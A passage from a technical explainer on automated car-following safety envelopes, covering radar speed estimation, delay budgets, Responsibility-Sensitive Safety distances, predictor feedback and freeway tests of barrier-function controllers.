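| Doppler | 2 | reference | reference |
| Constant-acceleration Kalman filter | 15 | 0.08 s | 8.6% |
| Constant-velocity Kalman filter | 25 | 0.15 s | 5.3% |
| Difference between successive distances | 98 | 0.25 s | 23.6% |
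| Assumption that objects do not move | 280 | not reported | not reported |

A separate simulation shows why. An object started moving towards the standing robot at 0.4 m/s and then stopped. With Doppler, the command changed 0.09 seconds after the safety condition required it, compared with 0.33 seconds with the constant-velocity filter. The constant-acceleration filter reacted as early as Doppler but kept reporting motion after the object stopped. During the approach, the Doppler speed had an error of 0.059 m/s, about a third of either filter's error. Most of the Doppler error probably comes from rounding, because the radar reports speed in steps of 0.189 m/s, which alone produces an error of 0.055 m/s.

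On average, the robot retreated farther with the constant-velocity filter than with Doppler, so caution does not explain the result. Adding margin by tightening the condition another 0.3 m/s did not make up the difference, and each Kalman filter still failed in 11 of the 54 encounters that left the least room. Using less noisy distances from a depth camera did not help much either, and the filters trailed Doppler by 0.20 to 0.25 seconds, longer than with radar distances.

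The comparison somewhat disadvantages Kalman filters. Mootz and colleagues gave their filters only distances, but a filter in a car can also use the Doppler speed. They also tuned the filters for the lowest average error on separate data, and a filter tuned for the fewest failures might have come closer. The study therefore supports measuring speed more strongly than it supports avoiding filters.

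It also concerned a robot that accepts speed commands. For such a robot, the only information the envelope needs about the other object's motion is how fast the distance to it is changing. The same is true of a car under the simple time-gap limit. But an envelope that accounts for actuator lag still has to infer the lead vehicle's acceleration from successive Doppler readings, with the delays listed in the tables above. *Survey on Ranging Sensors and Cooperative Techniques for Relative Positioning of Vehicles* notes this limitation for both radars and laser scanners, and presents radio messages between vehicles as the way around it.

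### How accurate automotive radar is

Wang, Gunter and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units*, compared the factory radar of a 2019 SUV with satellite positioning in the SUV and the vehicle ahead. Over 15 minutes of freeway traffic near Nashville, the differences between the two methods had standard deviations of 0.70 metres for the gap and 0.20 m/s for relative speed. The satellite receivers contributed some of that error, so the radar's own error was probably smaller.

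Errors of this size hardly matter for the simple limit with the Nashville settings. The gap error shifts the limit by about 0.04 m/s² and the speed error by 0.1 m/s². An acceleration estimate is more sensitive to speed errors. If they were independent from one reading to the next at 20 readings a second, a line fitted to five readings would give an acceleration error of 1.3 m/s², twice the figure in the worked example.

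Manufacturers' figures are in the same range. Bhadani and colleagues cite an accuracy of 0.1 metres and 0.12 m/s for Bosch's LRR3 long-range radar, which delivers 12.5 readings a second. If the 0.12 m/s is random error, fitting a line to five speed readings gives an acceleration estimate with an error of 0.47 m/s² and a delay of 0.16 seconds. The Continental radar in *An RLS-Based Instantaneous Velocity Estimator for Extended Radar Tracking* (2020) also resolves speed to 0.12 m/s, but position only to 0.4 metres. The smartmicro units in *Continuous-time Radar-inertial Odometry for Automotive Radars* (2022) have a range accuracy of half a metre or 1 percent of the distance, whichever is larger, which is 0.6 metres at a 60-metre gap.

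The readings are also late before any filter receives them, because the radar needs time to process the echoes. *Data-Driven Object Vehicle Estimation by Radar Accuracy Modeling with Weighted Interpolation* compared 193,324 radar samples from real driving with precise satellite positions. The errors grew with distance and with relative speed. The study's explanation for why the lengthwise error grew with relative speed is radar latency. This makes sense because a late reading gives the gap as it was a moment earlier, and the faster the gap is changing, the further off that reading is.

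If each reading has a time stamp, software can partly correct for this delay. *RAGE* (2026), an estimator of tyre grip for autonomous race cars, inserts each radar reading at the time the sensor captured it rather than when it arrived. A car-following envelope could do the same and then account for its own car's known motion since that time, but not for anything the lead vehicle's driver had done in the meantime.

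A pulsed Doppler radar can measure speeds only up to a limit set by its pulse rate, and it reports a faster speed as a different one within that limit. Bhadani and colleagues calculate a limit of 15.6 m/s in either direction for a 24 GHz radar that sends 5,000 pulses a second. This radar cannot distinguish speeds that differ by 31.25 m/s, so a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 30 m/s would measure it as moving away at 1.25 m/s. Designers can raise the limit by increasing the pulse rate, or they can check the reported speed against the change in measured distance.

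### Missed, false and switched detections

All the estimators above assume that each reading belongs to the lead vehicle and contains only a modest error. When the radar misses the vehicle, a filter can only continue its last estimate. Mootz and colleagues kept a missed object for up to eight readings, or 0.4 seconds. If a lead vehicle started braking at 6 m/s² at the start of that period, its speed would drop by 2.4 m/s unnoticed, and the simple limit would be 1.2 m/s² too high. After that, the designer has to choose between driving as if the road were clear and braking for a vehicle that may have left. In the robot's envelope, an empty list of detections removed the limit.

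Missed readings affect speed estimates most when speed is inferred from distances. When the simulated radar detected objects only 60 percent of the time, failures rose from 2 to 7 with Doppler and from 25 to 101 with the constant-velocity filter. Each Doppler reading gives speed directly, while a filter that uses distances has to rebuild its speed estimate after missed readings.

A radar's reflecting point can also switch from one part of a vehicle to another. Bhadani and colleagues had a similar problem with their laser, whose beam could hit the rear bumper in one scan and a tyre in the next. A jump of 27 centimetres between two scans looks like a speed of 20 m/s. In the robot study, the team made the reflecting point switch in 20 percent of readings. Failures rose to 7 with Doppler, 43 with the constant-velocity filter and 79 with the constant-acceleration filter. The constant-acceleration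 filter had been the better of the two filters in clean conditions, but did worse here, presumably because it treated the jumps as acceleration.

Estimators usually guard against bad readings by discarding those that differ too much from the prediction. *RAGE* does this to remove ghosts, which are false detections caused, for example, by an echo bouncing off a wall. It can be strict because it uses the radar to measure the race car's own motion, so readings from other moving objects should be discarded too. In car following, some of the readings that differ most from the prediction are real and important. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the measured gap can halve from one reading to the next. If the filter rejects that jump, the controller keeps following a vehicle that is no longer directly ahead, but if the filter accepts every jump, the controller brakes for ghosts.

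Waiting for two or three more readings, which takes 0.10 to 0.15 seconds, settles many such cases. Even then, a program that starts tracking the new vehicle only once it is in the lane has no history of its speed, and a line fitted to twenty readings needs almost a second of data before it can give the first acceleration. Software that already tracks vehicles in the neighbouring lanes can carry their histories over if it matches each echo to the right vehicle. The proof for the robot's envelope covers none of these failures, because it assumes that the radar detects every relevant object continuously and that each error stays within a known bound.

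## Enlarging the gap to pay for delay

Smoothing a speed estimate delays it, and the radar, software and brakes add more delay. Engineers can shorten some of these delays but can't remove them all. Extra following distance can cover the rest, and the equations for the time-gap limit give that distance in metres.

### What a late lead speed costs

Suppose the simple limit uses the car's current speed but a lead speed that is δ seconds old. While the lead vehicle brakes at a rate *b*, the old value is too high by *b·δ*, so the limit permits too much acceleration. The spare distance then changes at the rate

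dh/dt = −k·h − b·δ

For a car that starts exactly on the boundary, the solution is

h(t) = −(b·δ/k)·(1 − e^(−k·t))

With *b* = 3 m/s², δ = 0.3 s and *k* = 0.1 per second, the car's gap is 3.5 metres shorter than its minimum after five seconds of braking.

The term −*k·h* moves the car back towards the safe set even while the lead vehicle is braking. Without it, the shortfall would grow by *b·δ* metres every second, reaching a total of the lead vehicle's speed loss multiplied by δ. The shortfall can never exceed this product, however the lead driver brakes. The limit is 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 metres in the example and 9 metres for a stop from 30 m/s. For that stop, the formula gives 5.7 metres if the lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and 7.1 metres at 6 m/s², because harder braking leaves less time for recovery.

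The shortfall is smaller if the car's own speed is equally late. This happens when the program uses the radar's relative speed without correcting for the car's change in speed since the measurement. Once the car is braking, the old relative speed includes some closing speed that the car has already lost, so the envelope brakes a little harder. In the same five-second event, this reduces the shortfall to about 1.2 metres. The effect reverses when the car is speeding up towards a slower vehicle.

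A late gap reading matters much less. If the car is closing at 5 m/s, a reading 0.3 seconds old overstates the gap by 1.5 metres, which raises the limit by less than 0.1 m/s².

### Where to add the distance

The simplest remedy is to increase the standstill distance *s0* by the largest expected shortfall. With 3.5 metres added, the car in the example still falls 3.5 metres short of the enlarged gap, but is exactly on the original boundary.

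A designer can raise the time gap *T* instead, but the distance this adds shrinks as the car slows. After five seconds of braking, the following car is travelling at about 21 m/s, so adding 3.5 metres to the gap requires raising *T* by 0.17 seconds. At 30 m/s, the same increase adds 5 metres.

A longer time gap cannot compensate for the delay in a full stop, because the distance it adds shrinks to zero as the car stops. If *s0* is zero and *h* is still negative once the car has stopped, it has hit the vehicle ahead. With the Nashville settings, a delay of 0.3 seconds, and a lead vehicle that stops from 30 m/s at 6 m/s², the car hits the lead vehicle at 2 to 3 m/s. Its brakes could easily prevent this, but with *k* = 0.1 the formula restores the missing distance too slowly.

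To cover every stop from 30 m/s on its own, *s0* must be the full 9 metres, which leaves a large gap between queued cars. A smaller *s0* is enough if the envelope also applies the minimum-braking safeguard suggested earlier for cut-ins, since that keeps the brakes on until the speeds match.

An envelope that accounts for actuator lag needs a similar allowance for errors in the lead vehicle's acceleration. If the estimate is too high by *e*, its equation becomes

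d²h/dt² + (k1 + k2)·dh/dt + k1·k2·h = −e

A constant error eventually shifts *h* by −*e*/(*k1·k2*). With *k1* = 0.1 and *k2* = 2, that is 5 metres for every 1 m/s². The shift takes tens of seconds to develop fully, so an error that lasts only as long as one braking event has a smaller effect. A small permanent bias is easy to overlook and can shift *h* as much as a large brief error. An estimate that is always 0.5 m/s² too high shortens the gap by 2.5 metres on every drive.

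### A delay budget

A delay budget lists every stage between the lead vehicle's braking and the car's own. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical response time of a few tenths of a second for automated vehicles, and 0.5 to 1 second for the powertrain of a passenger car. The table divides a total of 0.85 seconds into stages. Its figures are illustrative, and an engineer would replace them with measurements from the actual car.

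The last column gives the most distance that each stage's delay can take from the gap when the lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² for five seconds and *T* is 2 seconds. If a stage delays only the lead speed, this distance is the delay times the 15 m/s that the lead vehicle loses. For a stage that delays the whole command, it is roughly the delay times the largest closing speed, which on the boundary is *T·b*, or 6 m/s.

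| Stage | Delay | What arrives late | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar processing | 0.05 s | Lead speed | 0.75 m |
| Age of the newest reading when the software runs | up to 0.05 s | Lead speed | 0.75 m |
| Average of five speed readings | 0.10 s | Lead speed | 1.5 m |
| Holding each command until the next cycle | up to 0.05 s | Command | 0.3 m |
| Brake dead time, before any response | 0.10 s | Command | 0.6 m |
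| Brake lag, as a time constant | 0.50 s | Command | 3.0 m |
| Total | 0.85 s | | 6.9 m |

The delays of stages that run in sequence add up. The filter and the brake lag respond gradually, but they belong in the sum because their effect on a long braking event is nearly the same as that of a pure delay. The wheel-speed sensor's delay is not added because the sensor runs in parallel with the radar, so it affects only the measurement of the car's own speed.

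The two waiting times vary from cycle to cycle and average half the values shown. A guarantee has to use the full values, while the averages are better for predicting a typical drive. Engineers also have to avoid counting a stage twice. A brake delay measured from the moment the software sends a command already includes the message's time on the car's data network. If the envelope models the brake lag, they should replace the brake-lag row with an allowance for errors in the lead vehicle's acceleration.

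Multiplying the whole 0.85 seconds by the lead vehicle's speed loss would give 12.8 metres, almost twice the total in the table. Cutting a tenth of a second from the filter saves two and a half times as much distance as cutting it from the brakes, even though the brakes are by far the slowest stage.

A test with a heavy truck shows how much distance slow brakes can require. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* reports that the truck repeatedly came closer than its safe distance under a barrier function that ignored the delay. Its actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². The team then lowered the command by an amount that depended on the spare distance, which also made the truck follow further back in steady driving. Of the nine settings they tried, with three runs each, the five that added at least 4.3 metres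 to the steady following distance kept the truck in its safe set, and the four that added 3.5 metres or less did not.

The proven bounds were not a reliable way to predict which settings would work. Two successful settings produced nearly identical driving, but the guaranteed maximum violation was 7 metres for one and 202 metres for the other. The guarantee was tighter when the correction grew steeply near the boundary, where the truck most needed correcting.

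### A distance rule with the response time written in

The time-gap rule doesn't show how much of the gap is there to cover delay, but Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars, does. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which defines a safe following distance for a given response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives a full proof of the later version of the rule.

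The derivation assumes the worst behaviour that the rule allows for. The lead vehicle, at speed *vl*, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate *bl* until it stops. It travels

vl²/(2·bl)

During the response time ρ, the following car does nothing about this and may even accelerate at its maximum rate *am*. It travels

v·ρ + am·ρ²/2

and reaches the speed *v* + *am·ρ*. It then brakes at a rate *bf* until it stops, which takes another

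(v + am·ρ)²/(2·bf)

The gap must exceed the following car's total distance minus the lead vehicle's:

s > v·ρ + am·ρ²/2 + (v + am·ρ)²/(2·bf) − vl²/(2·bl)

If the right side is negative, any positive gap is enough.

This formula compares only the final positions, so the proof must also rule out a collision along the way. It assumes that the following car brakes less hard than the lead vehicle. The gap then cannot shrink and later grow, so it is smallest either at the start or when the following car stops, and the rule covers both. If the following car could brake harder than the lead vehicle, the vehicles might be closest in the middle of the manoeuvre, which the comparison would not check.

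Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s and the following car's response time is 0.5 seconds. The following car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². Hasuo cites these rates as an example. The following car travels 15.25 metres during the response and then 120 metres while braking. The lead vehicle stops in 56 metres, so the required gap is 79 metres. The table gives results for other response times and for a following car that brakes at 6 m/s².

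| Response time | Gap if the car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if the car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 70 m | 31 m |
| 0.5 s | 79 m | 39 m |
| 0.85 s | 96 m | 54 m |
| 1.0 s | 103 m | 60 m |

At 4 m/s², every extra tenth of a second of response time adds almost 5 metres to the required gap. The car covers 3 metres at its initial speed, and the rest comes from the acceleration, which lengthens the later braking. An envelope that already forbids acceleration near the edge of the safe set could leave out that part, saving 8 metres at a response time of 0.5 seconds.

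The assumed braking rates affect the required gap more than the delay does. The first version of the rule gave both vehicles the same maximum braking rate. At 8 m/s², a response time of 0.5 seconds requires a gap of only 19 metres. The later version lets the car brake comfortably, which adds 60 metres. The two-second rule gives a gap of 60 metres at 30 m/s, which the table shows is enough for a one-second response followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², the same gap leaves less than a tenth of a second for the response.

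Unlike the time-gap function, RSS accounts for braking limits. At 30 m/s behind a stationary vehicle, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it requires a gap of 135 metres, while the two-second rule requires only 60.

The rule also works as an envelope. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, point out that the required response doesn't depend on how the car is otherwise driven, so engineers can place the rule on top of any driving policy, including a human driver. They contrast it with automatic emergency braking, which usually acts when the gap divided by the closing speed falls below about two seconds. If a car travels at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s, such a system would accept a gap of three centimetres, because it doesn't account for the vehicle ahead braking.

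Sudden braking at 4 m/s² at the edge of the safe distance could surprise the driver behind, so the 2018 version increases the braking gradually. This also lengthens the stopping distance. If the braking grows from zero to 4 m/s² over one second, the car needs about 15 metres more to stop from 30 m/s, the same as if full braking had started half a second late.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* argues that assuming the worst case removes the need to guess what other drivers intend. The guarantee still depends on the assumed values, which Mobileye leaves to industry and regulators to set. For example, a lead vehicle that hits an obstacle can stop faster than any brakes would allow.

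### Predicting ahead

A program can compensate for part of the delay without enlarging the gap. If the brakes respond half a second late, the commands from the last half second have not taken effect yet, but the program has a record of them. It can use them, along with the car's current speed and position, to calculate what the speed and position will be when a new command takes effect. It then computes the limit for that future state. Control engineers call this predictor feedback.

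In an earlier example, a car at 30 m/s was 70 metres behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, and the simple limit was −2.0 m/s². Suppose the brakes have a dead time of half a second and the envelope has commanded −2.0 m/s² throughout the last half second. Half a second from now, the car will be travelling at 29 m/s with a gap of 67.75 metres, if the lead vehicle holds its speed. The limit for that state is −1.5 m/s². Without the prediction, the envelope would keep commanding −2.0 m/s² because it would not account for braking that has been commanded but has not yet taken effect.

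Molnar and colleagues prove that a car with an exact prediction stays safe despite the delay. The guarantee begins only after one full delay, because nothing can change the commands already sent. After a cut-in with a closing speed of 5 m/s and a half-second delay, the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres before the envelope has any influence.

The program must also predict the lead vehicle's motion, but it has no list of that vehicle's commands. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the delay was one second and the time gap only half a second. Without prediction, the car got closer than its safe distance even when the lead vehicle held a constant speed. When the prediction assumed constant lead speed, the car stayed safe until the lead vehicle began to brake at 2 m/s², and then left the safe set.

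To solve this, the team assumed that the lead vehicle might brake at up to 2.5 m/s² during the delay, so the program subtracts 2.5 m/s from the predicted lead speed and 1.25 metres from the predicted lead position. The car then stayed safe and kept only a small extra distance, which works out at about 2 metres in steady driving. This distance is small because their *k* is large, at 3 per second. In general, the extra distance is *b·τ*/*k* + *b·τ*²/2 for an assumed braking rate *b* and a delay τ. With the Nashville value of *k* = 0.1, the same assumption would add 26 metres.

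With such a small *k*, prediction can increase the shortfall. If the program predicts its own car's motion exactly but assumes the lead speed is constant, its value for the lead speed is too high by *b·τ* whenever the lead vehicle brakes, as it would be with a late reading. In the five-second event with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the shortfall is 3.5 metres, compared with 1.2 metres for a late command without prediction. The same thing happened with the lag-aware limit when it left out the lead vehicle's acceleration.

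Including that acceleration removes most of the shortfall in the example, leaving about 0.14 metres. If the program measures how hard the lead vehicle is braking and assumes that this will continue, its prediction is wrong only when the braking changes. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) simulated this approach for a truck with a delay of 0.5 seconds, a two-second time gap and a lead vehicle that shared its motion by radio. The truck stayed safe behind a vehicle that braked hard to a stop, even though the brakes also had a lag that the predictor did not include. A design without prediction, which treated the whole delay as a disturbance, commanded much stronger braking and still fell slightly short of the safe distance.

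Delays in the radio link are also worth compensating for. In the simulations in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026), correcting for a communication delay of only 0.05 seconds reduced the spacing error, although the commanded acceleration overshot slightly more.

No predictor can anticipate a driver who has not yet decided to brake. If the driver ahead starts braking at a rate *b*, the following car's earlier commands still determine its motion for the next τ seconds, and the spare distance falls by *b·τ*²/2. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², this is one metre. A human driver has no planned acceleration to transmit, but a lead vehicle that drove itself could send its plan by radio and prevent this loss. Molnar and colleagues assume this in their first truck simulation.

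*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other problems, limited braking and a delay that the program doesn't know exactly. In the simulation, a car at 20 m/s approaches a vehicle at 14 m/s, with a delay of 1.2 seconds and a braking limit of 1.96 m/s². Without prediction, the car violated both the safe distance and the braking limit. With an exact prediction, its acceleration matched the acceleration without delay, shifted in time. When the program assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car violated the safe distance again, until the team added a margin that grew near the boundary. Such a margin is useful because brake delays vary with temperature, load and wear. But the lead vehicle held a constant speed throughout, so the simulation doesn't test the hardest part of the prediction, which is how the lead vehicle's speed will change.

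### What longer gaps cost

Larger gaps reduce how many vehicles a lane can carry. *Throughput of Freeway Networks under Ramp Metering Subject to Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2023) calculates the time between successive front bumpers as the time gap plus the time to cover the standstill distance and one vehicle length. For five-metre cars at 30 m/s with *T* = 2 s and *s0* = 0, this is 2.17 seconds, or about 1,660 vehicles an hour. Raising *T* to 2.5 s reduces the flow to 1,350. Keeping *T* at 2 s and adding 9 metres of standstill distance gives 1,460. The RSS distances for a car that brakes at 4 m/s² give about 1,280 vehicles an hour with a response time of 0.5 seconds and 1,000 with one second.

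These figures apply only if every vehicle keeps the same gap. If 4 percent of vehicles follow at 2.5 seconds and the rest at 2 seconds, the lane loses less than 1 percent of its capacity. An experiment with one car has practically no effect on capacity, so the loss matters mainly to a manufacturer that wants to sell such a system widely.

Gaps much above two seconds are also unusual. According to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), human drivers typically keep a gap of 1 to 2 seconds, and the international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, covers settings from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

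Delay also limits how far engineers can shorten the gap to win back capacity. In a line of automated cars, stop-and-go waves grow when each car amplifies the braking of the one ahead. *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2025) shows that cars using only their own sensors can avoid this amplification if the time gap is more than twice the longest actuator delay. For a delay of 0.5 seconds, the gap must therefore exceed one second to meet this condition. If each car also receives the acceleration of the one ahead by radio and gives it a weight of 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.67 seconds. The proof does not show that every shorter gap fails. It also covers only the growth of waves, so a gap that satisfies it may still be too short for an emergency stop.

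Larger gaps may also attract more cut-ins, but the studies of delay and capacity discussed here don't measure how quickly cut-ins increase with the gap. Each cut-in delays the car's arrival by about 2.2 seconds with a two-second gap, or 2.7 seconds with a 2.5-second gap, because the car eventually drops back behind the new vehicle. Thirty cut-ins in an hour would delay it by little more than a minute.

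The effect on safety is harder to judge. A five-metre vehicle that enters the middle of a 75-metre gap leaves 35 metres ahead of the car, compared with about 27 in the earlier 60-metre example, so each cut-in is less dangerous. But the car is still 25 metres short of the original two-second distance, far more than the 7 metres in the delay budget. If the extra 15 metres lead to many more cut-ins, the car could spend more time too close to the vehicle ahead than with the shorter gap and the uncorrected delay.

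## Installing the envelope in a car and testing it in traffic

On a real car, the envelope's command passes through several computers before the brakes respond, and each can delay or alter it. Other drivers also change lanes and brake without warning. Engineers at Vanderbilt University have tested envelopes over hand-written controllers in these conditions several times, and a group from the University of Michigan has done so with a truck.

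### From the cruise-control buttons to the brakes

In the earlier example, a car at 30 m/s is 70 metres behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, and the driver has set the cruise control to 30 m/s with the factory buttons. The car's electronic modules exchange such values over a controller area network (CAN), shared wiring that carries short digital messages. For the 2021–22 drives, Gunter and colleagues connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to this network to read the set speed, the car's own speed and the radar measurements.

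The nominal controller and the envelope ran on this computer as separate programs. The nominal controller was a PID controller, which combines the current speed error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The team had designed it to reach the set speed quickly, with no regard for comfort. In the example, the car is already at its set speed, so the controller outputs zero acceleration. The envelope calculates a cap of −2.0 m/s² and sends that instead, because it is lower.

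An interface device from Comma.ai then intercepts the factory cruise control's acceleration message and substitutes the team's value. Toyota's control unit receives the −2.0 and turns it into throttle or brake. The experimenters therefore don't have to build a braking system, but they also don't control how the unit carries out the command. They assume in their model that the car immediately starts slowing at 2.0 m/s².

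Both programs ran twenty times a second without being synchronised, so a request that passed through both could wait up to 0.05 seconds at each, or 0.1 seconds in total. The radar readings go directly to the envelope, so the cap should be delayed by only one cycle. Even if the lead speed were 0.1 seconds late, the bound derived earlier limits the loss to 1.5 metres when the lead vehicle slows by 15 m/s. These figures exclude the delays in the radar and the brakes.

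*A Research Testbed for Experimental Connectivity and Automation in Cars* (Nice, 2024) describes a later version of the equipment, which cost less than $500 per car and fitted under the passenger seat. Installing it carries a risk because it requires taking apart and reassembling part of the car's interior. During the 100-car test, missed cable connections caused temporary faults in factory systems, including a parking brake that did not work. No envelope formula covers these faults, so a refitted car's ordinary functions need to be checked before it goes on the road.

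### Sudden targets and stalled programs

An upper limit on acceleration does not restrict braking, even when the braking is unnecessary. This mattered once the Vanderbilt team began taking the target speed from the electronic speed-limit signs on Interstate 24, because the target could then drop by about 5 m/s at once. The nominal controller requested 0.8 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed error, so such a drop would have made the car brake at 4 m/s² even on an empty road. The envelope would have forwarded the command unchanged.

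Nice describes a ramp that prevents this by changing the target gradually, raising it by at most 1.5 m/s or lowering it by at most 2 m/s, presumably per second. The car then brakes at no more than 2 m/s² when a sign shows a lower speed. While the driver is in control, the software keeps resetting the target to the car's current speed, so that the target doesn't jump when the system is engaged.

As a second safeguard, the program that replaces Toyota's messages (libpanda) checks that new commands keep arriving fast enough. If the controller crashes or stalls, libpanda stops replacing messages, and the car behaves like a stock vehicle again. The team first needed this check because Toyota's modules report an error when commands arrive too slowly, and later extended it to other makes.

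This "control heartbeat" detects missing commands but not wrong ones. If the radar data froze and the envelope kept calculating caps from the last reading, commands would still arrive on time and the check would pass, even as the car drove towards a vehicle whose position was out of date. An envelope can guard against this by checking the age of its inputs and stopping its commands when the inputs are too old. The envelope also shares one small computer with the nominal controller, so a nominal controller that overloads the processor can slow the envelope. This is a small risk with a PID controller but a larger one with a neural network, which needs far more computation.

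### What the driver can catch

The trained driver is the last safety layer. For the speed-limit tests, the team told drivers to abandon a run if the road did not allow a safe experiment.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a RAV4's drive in heavy traffic on Interstate 24 on the morning of 16 November 2022. The controller could set the acceleration only while the car's adaptive cruise control was engaged. After a disengagement, the driver restored a suitable gap by hand before switching the controller back on. When the controller had disengaged and traffic seemed likely to stay below 20 mph for a while, the driver followed the computed commands manually. A researcher in the passenger seat monitored the computer, so the driver didn't have to watch a screen.

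A driver can handle a slowly developing situation, such as a lane closure, much better than a missing brake command. Suppose the car is travelling 60 metres behind another vehicle, both at 30 m/s, and the lead vehicle brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². If the envelope has failed and the car holds its speed, the driver must start braking equally hard within two seconds to avoid a collision.

Two seconds would be enough for an attentive person who was driving, but a supervising driver expects the car to brake by itself and must first notice that it isn't braking. Even a working envelope would be braking at only 2.4 m/s² after one second, so a failure to brake is not obvious before then. If the driver needs one second to notice and another 1.5 seconds to react, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 13 m/s (30 mph).

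Drivers can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on a rule for taking over, such as braking whenever the lead vehicle's brake lights come on and the car has not begun to slow. Such a rule causes more takeovers, some of them unnecessary, which is acceptable on a public road. However, early takeovers also remove the most dangerous seconds from the recorded data.

### How to judge an envelope from a recording

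A collision-free drive is weak evidence that an envelope works if nobody nearby braked hard. In the 2025 freeway test, Gunter and colleagues therefore analysed separately whether a car that starts in the safe set stays there (forward invariance), whether a car outside it returns (recovery), and whether the car avoids collisions.

The analyst first has to divide the recording into episodes with one lead vehicle each. In the 2021–22 data, an episode began when a vehicle changed into the car's lane or came within radar range. It ended when that vehicle left the lane or radar range, or when another vehicle cut in closer. Episodes that began inside the safe set tested forward invariance. Those that began with a large violation tested recovery until the car regained its two-second gap, and Gunter and colleagues counted the rest of the episode towards forward invariance.

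For example, the earlier cut-in at 30 m/s left the car with a gap of 27 metres, 33 short of its required 60. Suppose the gap slowly recovers to 60 metres, then the lead vehicle brakes and the car ends up 3 metres short of its minimum gap. Measured as a single episode, the shortfall would be 33 metres. Dividing the episode separates the 33 metres attributed to the other driver from the 3 metres attributed to the car's own control.

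For forward invariance, the most useful measure is the largest shortfall below the minimum gap in each episode, together with the speed at which it occurred. The share of time spent in violation is a poor measure because it can make many violations of a few centimetres look worse than one of several metres. Behind a slower vehicle, a nominal controller that always commands more speed keeps the car close to the boundary, where sensor noise alone can make the measured gap fall below the minimum about half the time.

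The analyst can judge recovery by comparing the shrinking violation with the exponential curve from the proof. With *k* = 0.1 per second, a car that is 5 metres outside the safe set should recover at 0.5 metres per second, which is easy to see in the data. At one metre, the expected rate is only 0.1 metres per second, and a speed error of that size can hide it, so the analyst needs to average small violations over several seconds. The analyst also has to plot the gap itself, because the safety function can improve while the car is still getting closer to the vehicle ahead.

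For collision avoidance, the smallest gap needs to be reported with the closing speed at that moment. At a gap of 12 metres, a car closing at 1 m/s needs to brake at 0.04 m/s² to match speeds in time, while a car closing at 10 m/s needs to brake at 4.2 m/s².

Finally, the team shouldn't rely only on the car's control sensors to measure its performance. If the radar overstates every gap by 2 metres, the envelope keeps the car 2 metres too close, and the radar recording shows no violation. A satellite receiver in each vehicle would reveal this kind of error, at least when a member of the team drives the lead vehicle. The recording should also mark every stretch of manual driving, so that nobody credits the envelope with a gap that the driver kept.

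### Results from two freeway tests

The table gives the main results of the two tests.

| | 2021–22 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving analysed | 1.9 hours, mostly on freeways | 1.17 hours in freeway congestion |
| Forward invariance | Largest shortfall 8.7 m, smallest time gap 1.17 s | Largest shortfall 3.4 m, 90% of violations under 2 m |
| Recovery | Returned to the safe set after all 55 cut-ins | Moving back towards the safe set more than 98% of the time when over 5 m outside |
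| Collision avoidance | No collisions | No collisions, smallest gap 11.7 m |

The first test, on a busy road, produced 106 car-following episodes, of which 51 began inside the safe set and 55 outside. The proof covers only episodes that begin inside the set, so it did not apply to the other 55. Cut-ins occurred about 29 times an hour.

The two figures for forward invariance in the first test are probably less alarming than they sound together, because neither describes a car close behind another at full freeway speed. A time gap of 1.17 seconds is 0.83 seconds too short, but the shortfall never exceeded 8.7 metres, so the car can't have been travelling faster than 10.5 m/s (23 mph) at that moment. The 8.7-metre shortfall occurred at that speed or above, and at 30 m/s it would have left a time gap of 1.71 seconds.

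Recovery after all 55 cut-ins is a good result, but some recoveries did not require the envelope to intervene. Gunter and colleagues show one case where a faster vehicle cut in and the gap reopened by itself. For instance, if a vehicle at 33 m/s enters 40 metres ahead of a car at 30 m/s, the envelope caps acceleration at +0.5 m/s². A controller holding its speed requests zero acceleration, so the envelope does not intervene. An evaluation of recovery should report these cases separately from cut-ins by slower vehicles.

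The 98 percent in the second test is the share of the time far outside the safe set that the car spent moving in the right direction. It doesn't mean that the car failed to recover from 2 percent of the cut-ins.

The smallest gap, 11.7 metres, is hard to interpret without the speed. At 5 m/s it is a comfortable gap of more than two seconds, but at 30 m/s it is 0.4 seconds. The test took place in congestion, and Gunter and colleagues describe the car as far from any collision throughout.

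The fall in the maximum shortfall from 8.7 to 3.4 metres may reflect the test conditions rather than progress. The shortfall depends strongly on how much speed the lead vehicle loses, and a congested freeway offers fewer chances to brake from high speed. The second test was also shorter, and a shorter test tends to have a smaller maximum. *Formal Safety and Cyber-Security in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Gunter's dissertation, concludes from the experiments that barrier functions do not provide formal safety in real conditions but can be used in practice to supervise otherwise unsafe controllers.

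### Why the gap was too short

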